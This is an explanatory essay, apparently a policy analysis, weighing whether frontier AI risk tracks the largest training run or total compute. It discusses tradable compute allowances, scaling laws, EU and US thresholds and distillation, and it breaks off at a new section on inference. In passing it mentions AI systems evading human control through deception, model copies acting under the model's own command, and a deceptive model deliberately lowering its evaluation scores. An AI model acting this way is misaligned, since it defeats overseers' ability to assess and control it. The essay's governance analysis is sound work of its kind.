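# Does frontier AI risk grow with the largest training run or with total compute?

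## The two quantities and what a tradable allowance is

Compute is the calculation that computer chips perform to train an AI model and then to run it for as long as people use it. Chips are expensive and can be counted, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check how many a developer is using, so some proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI would limit compute directly.

A limit on AI compute must apply to some quantity, and people disagree about which one. On the largest-run view, catastrophic risk (such as an attack with mass casualties or a system that its makers can no longer control) depends on the size of the biggest training run, because that run yields the most capable model. On the aggregate view, risk depends on the total compute in use, whoever holds it, because harm could come from running models, from running many copies of one model at once, or from the spread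 of a dangerous ability to more actors. The disagreement matters most if the law lets companies buy and sell their shares of the limit, since a sale can increase one company's share without changing the total.

### FLOP, training runs, inference and H100-equivalents

Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this count from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Counts this large are written in powers of ten, and a factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

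A training run is the computation that produces a model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks. (Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% when they wrote. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger item, so leaving it out would now hide a good deal.)

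The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI, estimates that the run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It separately estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours (one H100, a later Nvidia chip, working for one hour) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Both estimates rely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

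Grok 4 still held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, more than a year after its release. Another model has probably passed it since. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely disclose training compute, and the only public estimates for the closed models of 2026 seem to be outsiders' guesses. Estimates for earlier closed models are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but it marks the figure "speculative" and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible.

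Inference is running a trained model, whether for users, for a company's own work or to produce training data for another model. It uses a large share of AI chips. OpenAI, which serves around one billion users, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to reported figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and development had the larger share.

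To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), using the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

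These ratings come from specification sheets. Real performance differs from them, and for inference the gap is growing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A regulator counting in H100e would have seen only the 2.6-fold growth.

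### How far apart the two quantities are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but the estimate assumes that a chip takes one quarter to get from the seller into a working data center. With a lag of two quarters, the estimate would fall to about 12 million.

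The comparison with Grok 4 is simple arithmetic on these estimates, and nobody should read more precision into it than they have:

- 16 million H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP per second.
- Over a year (31.5 million seconds) that makes about 1.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if every chip ran at its rated peak without a break.
- Assume that the chips average 40% of the peak. The year's total is then about 4.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
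- 4.0 × 10²⁹ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶ ≈ 800.

In one year, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 800 times as much arithmetic as the largest known training run used.

The 40% is the weakest input, but Epoch AI's estimate in H100-hours provides a check that doesn't use it. A stock of 16 million chips supplies about 140 billion chip-hours a year, roughly 570 times the 246 million estimated for Grok 4's training. All the world's AI chips working together would have finished that training in about 15 hours. This result differs from the earlier one because the Grok 4 estimates imply that its chips averaged only about 29% of their 8-bit rating. Part of the shortfall may be due to precision, since a chip's rated speed roughly halves when it works with 16-bit numbers.

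Other assumptions also change the ratio. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, so its average over that year was closer to 10 million H100e. At 40% of peak, the compute available in 2025 was enough for nearly 500 training runs the size of Grok 4's. If an undisclosed 2026 run was four times the size of Grok 4's, the ratio falls from 800 to 200. But only very odd assumptions would bring the two quantities within a factor of ten of each other.

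The ratio has also been changing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, the ratio would shrink by about a third every year. It is hard to tell whether they hold, because there is less data on closed models after early 2025.

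### Who holds the compute

One developer's total compute is a third quantity, between the single run and the world total. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025. The shares in the last column are those estimates divided by a world stock of 16 million H100e.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of world stock |
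|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the stock. Epoch AI says the five together probably had less than half, but the share could be higher. If only 12 million H100e were running, the same 6.1 million would be just over half. The rest goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and to uses that have little to do with frontier AI, such as ranking posts on Instagram, which takes many of Meta's chips.

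On the assumptions above, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e could perform about 85 runs of Grok 4's size in a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest single site of late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

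Developers do not use all their chips for one training run because they also need chips for other work. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs (the usual AI chips), and likely more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time. The run would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve its users and try out new ideas.

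The table counts the compute each company uses, not what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, perhaps 4 million H100e in operation, and about half of that went to its cloud business. The largest holder would therefore be Google under a law that counts ownership, and probably OpenAI under one that counts use. Governments would have to agree on a cap, so the distribution among countries matters too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

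One company's compute may also grow as a share of the world total. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but OpenAI's compute did grow at about that rate through 2025.

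### Training or inference, one holder or everyone

The argument between the largest-run view and the aggregate view combines two questions. The first is whether the danger comes from training models or from running them. The second is whether the compute that matters is the largest holder's or the total across all holders. The answers are independent, so there are four combinations.

- Training by the largest holder. The usual measure is the biggest single run, currently Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as far as anyone outside can tell. The worry is about the first model to acquire some dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. (The biggest run is much smaller than the biggest developer's whole research budget. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs.)
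- Training by everyone. Epoch AI dates the first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and, extrapolating the trend, expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP add up to six times Grok 4, though none of them need be as large as Grok 4 was. The worry here is that thirty developers have thirty chances to make a serious mistake.
- Inference by the largest holder. This amount sets how many copies of a model, meaning running instances of it, a single controller can direct at once. Half of OpenAI's stock would be roughly 870,000 H100e. What people fear in this case is a workforce of copies under one command, whether the command belongs to a company, a thief or the model itself.
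- Inference by everyone. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives Epoch AI's upper bound for the number of AI agents that could soon exist in the world, nearly 2 billion, on the assumption that they run on cheap models. Here the harm might consist of a great many separate frauds and break-ins, none of which takes much compute.

The largest-run view counts training by the largest holder. The simple aggregate view adds up everyone's training and inference. Inference by a single holder doesn't clearly belong to either view. People who worry about it tend to take the aggregate view because they care about inference, but their fear is about concentration. If one controller's compute doubled while the world total stayed fixed, the aggregate measure would show no added risk, though these people would consider the situation considerably worse.

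### What a trade changes

A cap is a legal limit on the total compute of all holders combined. An allowance is a permit to use or own a stated amount under the cap, and it is tradable if the holder may sell it. Tradable allowances are modelled on emissions trading, in which a government caps the total tonnage of a pollutant, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets firms trade them so that reductions happen where they cost least. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but it is disputed whether a FLOP adds the same risk regardless of the training run it is used in.

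No cap of this kind on AI compute appears to be in force anywhere, so any figure for a cap or an allowance is hypothetical. Government compute rules so far impose duties such as reporting when a single training run exceeds a certain size or a computing cluster exceeds a certain speed. If governments froze the world total at 16 million H100e and gave each developer allowances for what it was using at the end of 2025, OpenAI would receive about 1.74 million and SpaceXAI about 615,000. Governments could also set the allowances in FLOP. One H100e running at 40% of its peak performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so Grok 4's training would use up the yearly allowance of about 20,000 chips (28,000 based on its H100-hours).

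A transfer of this sort has already happened without a cap. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e. Based on the end-2025 figures, the deal lowers SpaceXAI's compute to about 315,000 H100e, raises Anthropic's to about 1.49 million, and leaves their sum unchanged. The two companies would have to trade 300,000 allowances if allowances covered use, but none if they covered ownership, even though Anthropic would still be running the chips.

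If SpaceXAI sells its entire allocation to OpenAI, the world total stays at 16 million, but the largest user's amount rises by 35%, to about 2.36 million. If OpenAI instead sells 900,000 allowances in equal parts to eight smaller firms, the total is again unchanged, but OpenAI drops to about 840,000, Google DeepMind becomes the largest user, and each buyer can match Grok 4's training in about three months. Someone who thinks risk depends only on the total has no reason to object to either sale. Someone who fears concentration will object to the sale to OpenAI and may well welcome the sale to the eight firms, while someone who fears that too many actors will get dangerous models will take the opposite view.

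Buying allowances does not by itself make anyone's training run bigger. If OpenAI put every chip it had at the end of 2025 on one run for three months, at 40% of peak performance, the run would use about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twenty times as much as the largest known run. Adding SpaceXAI's allocation would raise the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁸. Runs have stayed smaller so far mostly because the chips have other work to do, so the effect of a trade on the largest run depends on whether the buyer wants the extra chips for training.

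## The argument that the largest training run sets the risk

Governments that have written compute into AI rules have mostly measured single training runs, which is the quantity that matters on the largest-run view. The argument for that view has four steps:

- More training compute gives a model more capability.
- A new dangerous capability therefore appears first in the model with the most training compute.
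- The gravest harm, an AI system that its makers can no longer control, requires a capability of this kind.
- So a limit on the largest run limits the gravest risk.

If governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for fear that a bigger run would produce an uncontrollable model, the ban would work only if no run below that limit could produce one, by any method, for as long as the ban lasted. There is good evidence that bigger runs usually produce better models, but that isn't enough for the ban to work. Most of the dispute is about the stronger claim that no run below the limit could produce an uncontrollable model.

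### How loss falls with compute

During pre-training a language model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The loss measures how far off its predictions are, so a lower loss means a better predictor. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to the size of the run. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

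L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer gets the lowest loss for a given budget with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁵ FLOP that means about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.85. At 10²⁶ FLOP it means about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and the loss is 1.80. The avoidable part, above 1.69, shrinks from 0.158 to 0.111. So ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 30% of what is left. Heim and Koessler, assuming a low rental price for chips in 2024, put the cost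 of the smaller run at about $7 million and of the larger at about $70 million. (Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models, so both losses are extrapolations.)

The relation is smooth, so a developer or regulator who knows the size of a planned run can roughly predict its loss. The pattern seems to have held at larger scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other and had little time to improve its methods between releases, so the differences among them should mostly reflect compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, was on the trend or above it. This is one blogger's fit to a handful of models, and it covers only pre-training.

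### From loss to capability to risk

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute in regulation but call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and that each correlation is imperfect.

The relation between compute and loss is the tightest of the three, but it is a pattern in past data and holds for a given architecture and training method. It could weaken if developers moved away from deep learning, if pre-training came to matter less, or if text ran short. The formula above assumes that training data grow with the model, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 58 trillion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite an estimate that language models will have used up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, although synthetic data or private collections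 might delay this.

The relation between loss and capability is looser. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling, though on some of these tasks performance improved again with still more compute. On other tasks the ability has seemed to appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of early versions of GPT-3, whose arithmetic scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then jumped well above chance. Some researchers think that such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong, and that partial credit would show steady improvement. The defenders reply that right or wrong is often what people care about, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't.

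If jumps in capability are real, the largest run is the most likely place for a surprise, which supports the largest-run view and is a reason to watch that run closely. But jumps also weaken the view, because a legal limit has to be a specific number and nobody can say at how many FLOP the surprise will come. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other figure.

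A model's capability is an even looser guide to its risk. Heim and Koessler point out that the harm a capable model does depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Hooker adds that a compute rule treats two models with equal FLOP as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The argument for a limit can still allow that many capable models are harmless, because it requires only that a dangerous model must be a capable one. But a limit would stop the harmless models too.

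The step about loss of control has the least evidence. Plausibly, a system could evade its makers for long only if it were very good at planning, deceiving people and getting around security measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 listed evasion of human control through deception among its concerns. But the scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, and no similar formula gives the amount of compute at which a model becomes good enough at these things. The step also assumes that one model must have the whole capability, whereas many copies of a weaker model might manage together what a single copy can't.

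The largest-run view is weaker for biological weapons. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pathogen therefore has little reason to expect the danger to come from the largest run.

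### The view in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model as one such risk. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these duties apply from the start of the pre-training run and continue through later development. Under its timetable, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

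The 10²⁵ FLOP line isn't final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider whose model is over the line can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model under the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The Act also has a lower line for deciding what counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP and call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it tenfold after a month of public consultation.

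In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, report how they protected it and share the results of safety tests. As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model of that size. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. In 2024, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

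These rules attach duties to large runs but don't limit their size, though some treaty drafts would. A fixed threshold also eventually stops singling out the largest runs. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now one-fiftieth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, the largest known run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

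Both sides of the debate have suggested compute thresholds that move with the frontier. Heim and Koessler mention one set an order of magnitude below the highest-compute model, which at present would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hooker would tie the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year and combine compute with measures of performance. A moving threshold can select models for scrutiny, but it doesn't work as a limit on training runs, because a limit would stop the frontier from moving. Governments that want to stop runs at some size have to decide what size is dangerous in absolute terms.

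### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the clearest statement of the claim that new capabilities appear first in the largest runs. It argues that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so the risks people anticipated would probably appear in those models first.

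Hooker's evidence on the other side is a list of small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, loses easily to Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker attributes the gains to better data, to fine-tuning and to training on the outputs of stronger models. She also expects new architectures to change the relation between compute and performance again, as earlier ones did. The AI company Cohere, whose research lab Hooker headed, repeats the case for policymakers in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). (Cohere develops models itself, so it has an interest in how such rules turn out.)

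These comparisons show less about training compute than they appear to, because they are based on parameter counts. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a smaller model can be the larger training run. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only about 4 × 10²³. Hooker's examples are also all well behind the frontier of their day. They show that a later small model can beat an earlier large one, which defenders of the view accept, but they don't show a small run being the first to reach something new.

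GPT-5 is a better counterexample. Each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the one before, as Transformer reported, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to keep up the pattern. OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI has not published the numbers. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, so if Epoch AI is right, OpenAI's best model in the autumn of 2025 was not the one trained with the most compute.

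Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage after pre-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways to train models to reason through problems, which let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competitive pressure allowed.

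A companion piece by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy staff reports how much models improved after reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-high, probably a version of GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems where GPT-4o scored 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think longer when answering. R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

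Defenders of the largest-run view can answer that the exception is temporary. Scaling up post-training took little extra compute at first because it started so small. If it starts at a hundredth of pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training in eight months, and further growth then means a bigger run overall. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought such growth could not last much more than a year and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. AFP has since reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for its training compute.

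The answer seems right about the long run, but it leaves a gap. In the 2.5 years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. One of the very large runs of that period, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform the best models of other companies. So for a year or two the largest run was a poor guide to the most capable model, because a new method had just become available and was cheap to push. Nothing prevents that from happening again, and a new dangerous capability could appear in such a period as well as in any other. (GPT-5 does fit a looser version of the view. Its total development probably took more compute than that of GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.)

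### Better methods lower the compute needed

Reasoning training was an unusually large improvement, but methods improve all the time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms for language models halve the training compute needed for a given result every nine months. The estimate predates reasoning models. At that rate, a developer needs a tenth of the compute for the same result after about two and a half years.

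The biggest problem with a fixed limit on the size of training runs is that training methods improve. Suppose governments set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP because a run of that size with present methods could produce an uncontrollable model. If methods improve sixteenfold over three years, a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce the same model. That run would fall below the EU's current threshold for systemic risk and cost around $4 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. To prevent developers from training such a model, governments would have to cut the limit by 60% every year and enforce it against more and more developers as it fell.

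A fixed limit on the size of training runs would still slow progress. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved about 2.5-fold, for a combined gain of roughly twelvefold a year. If runs stayed the same size, only the 2.5-fold gain would remain, which is a little more than a third of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. Progress could be slower still, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods and may need large runs to discover what works at scale.

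Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, which equals the compute that would have given the same performance with the old methods. A limit on effective compute could stay fixed as methods improved, but Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now. There is no agreement on which measure of performance to use. A developer can't know a model's effective compute before training it, and publishing the figure would show competitors how much the developer's methods have improved.

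They also describe a dilemma about whether to raise or lower an ordinary threshold. Better methods make a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also bring more small companies and universities over it, which is a reason to raise it. It may also make sense to raise the threshold if society learns to handle a capability that seemed alarming at first, or if regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless. For a reporting rule, the choice affects paperwork and staffing, but raising a limit meant to keep a capability from existing defeats its purpose.

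### Thresholds as a first filter

The main reply to Hooker is that she holds compute thresholds to a standard they don't need to meet. Heim and Koessler want them to serve as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold gets the regulator's attention and has its capabilities tested, and the results determine which safety measures its developer must take. The filter can be wrong about many models and still be useful, as long as it misses few dangerous ones and the tests correct its other mistakes. Heim and Koessler compare it with the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society, although that number isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

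Cohere compares compute thresholds with thresholds in medicine and aviation, such as low birth weight in infants, where a well-measured relation links the number to the harm. Cohere is right that AI has no such relation, but the objection applies mostly to rules that treat the number as a final judgment of risk. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concede that thresholds are imprecise and defend them as a simple way to pre-select models.

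Other replies are about how training compute compares with capability evaluations. Evaluations give a better idea of a model's risk, but evaluators can only run them once the model exists, the results change with small differences in the questions, and a developer or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the scores. Training compute is known in advance, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. It is also hard to fake, and a developer that cuts compute to get under the threshold ends up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

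Heim and Koessler also think there is a limit to what developers can add after pre-training. They estimate that post-training and similar techniques provide gains equivalent to at most 5 to 20 times more training compute, and expected these gains to help large models at least as much as small ones, so that a small model would not overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggest a safety margin of about one order of magnitude to allow for improvements. They wrote this in 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Later developments partly support their view, because reasoning training needs a strong base model, but the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI describes would already be as large as the whole margin.

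The filter defence is a good one, but it does not justify a limit on training runs. Heim and Koessler say that a crude measure should go with light requirements that regulators can reverse, and that burdensome and definitive requirements need a better measure. A ban on runs above a certain size is about the most burdensome requirement a government could attach to compute, and it leaves no next stage, because nobody can evaluate a model that was never trained. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar distinction. If a rule makes developers register large models, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than the regulator intended, but a rule that forbids certain uses of a model requires careful weighing of costs and benefits.

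Heim and Koessler make an exception for strict requirements based on compute alone if the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of well-resourced companies. A defender of limits could use this to argue that stopping some harmless runs is justified when the possible harm is irreversible. That position is coherent, but it depends on the size of the harm, and the scaling laws do little to support it.

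### What counts as one run

So far "a run" has meant one continuous computation that turns text into a model. Developers no longer work that way, and the companion piece by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy staff describes how other computations feed into a model.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. Developers now use distillation at the frontier. Meta, for example, trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with the help of the much larger Behemoth. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data, which are training texts written by a model. Generating them with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case.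 Reinforcement learning may also take compute to build and run a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers of the one in training.

The rules differ in how much of this they include. The table shows what the two main ones include, according to Epoch AI.

| Compute spent on | Revoked US order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
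| Writing synthetic training data | Not counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Building reward models | Not counted | Not counted |

The EU's broader count comes from a recital of the AI Act, under which cumulative compute covers all activities meant to improve the model before its release. An annex to the Commission's guidelines explains how to calculate it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must include everything that contributes directly to updating the parameters, such as pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that providers can calculate the figure from the chips and their hours of use, or from the model's architecture, as the 6 × N × D rule does. Any method is acceptable if its overall error is within 30% of the reported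 figure. A model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it then has to document only its own changes. The rule spares thousands of small firms that fine-tune open-weight models. But if five companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, none of them would exceed the threshold, and the model would have had two and a half times the compute that its first developer reported. California's vetoed bill set an absolute threshold instead, under which a large model became a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

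Epoch AI also objects that even a rule that counted every item would add up FLOP with very different effects, since a unit of compute in reasoning training can improve a model much more than one in pre-training. These effects interact in ways that researchers don't yet understand well. And some gains need hardly any training compute, such as those from giving a model tools or, as Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), more compute when it answers. Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend most on compute, and it thinks regulators can keep using FLOP counts to select models for scrutiny if they revise those counts. The collaboration with Google DeepMind is relevant here because the EU's rules bind Google.

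### Counting a model's ancestry

A distilled model can be nearly as capable as its teacher after a far smaller training run. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use distillation to train a strong student below 10²⁵ FLOP. It adds that the EU might still catch the student, because the AI Act lets the Commission judge capabilities by benchmarks and other means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation and the reuse of models among the ways to get comparable capabilities from much less compute.

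For a limit on runs, distillation by itself is less of a problem than for a reporting rule. The teacher needed a run too, and if the limit held for the teacher, a student that only imitates it should be no more dangerous. The trouble comes when the student goes further than its teacher. Take a hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a developer that does the following:

- It trains model A with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
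- It spends 5 × 10²⁵ on having A write training texts.
- It trains model B on those texts with another 9 × 10²⁵.
- It improves B by reinforcement learning with 8 × 10²⁵.

If each of these is a separate run, the developer has obeyed the limit. If the law counts the same compute as the EU does, B has used 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds the limit. The total compute behind B, including the training of A, is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer could then use B to write training texts for a model C, and continue this way for as many years as it liked, with each model building on the last.

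The largest-run view rests on the idea that compute turns into capability. Capability can pass from one model to another, so to be consistent the view has to include the compute spent on a model and on every earlier model whose parameters or outputs went into it, with each earlier model counted once. This gives slightly more compute for DistilBERT than for BERT, which matches their nearly equal capabilities far better than the 3% figure for DistilBERT's own run.

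Ancestry has its own difficulties. A tiny model fine-tuned on a few hundred answers from a frontier model would inherit the frontier model's entire training compute but remain weak, so the figure is an upper bound. Models now write a good deal of the text on the internet, so unless ancestry requires a minimum share of the training data, almost every new model would descend from all the popular ones. Developers also discard some of the synthetic data they generate, and it isn't obvious whether the compute used to generate that part should count. The ancestors may also belong to other companies. Microsoft could say how much compute it used for phi-4, but only OpenAI knows how much it used for GPT-4o.

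A regulator would also have to track a model's ancestry instead of a single run. A run occupies a known set of chips for a few months, and a cloud provider can see it. An ancestry builds up over years across several sites and companies, and tracing it requires records of which model's outputs went into which training set. If a developer keeps building on its own models, the compute in their ancestry also gets closer each year to the total for all its successful training, so a developer with a modest stock of chips could reach a large figure given enough time.

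On the largest-run view, risk depends on the effective training compute in the whole ancestry of the single most heavily trained model.

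## Inference compute as a substitute for training compute

A model often does better at a task when it gets more compute to work on it, so its capabilities can grow after training ends, even though the compute used to train it and its predecessors is fixed. Two holders of the same model could therefore pose different risks if one has far more chips. If this effect is large, a limit on training runs misses part of what makes a model dangerous.

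### Three ways to spend more compute on a task

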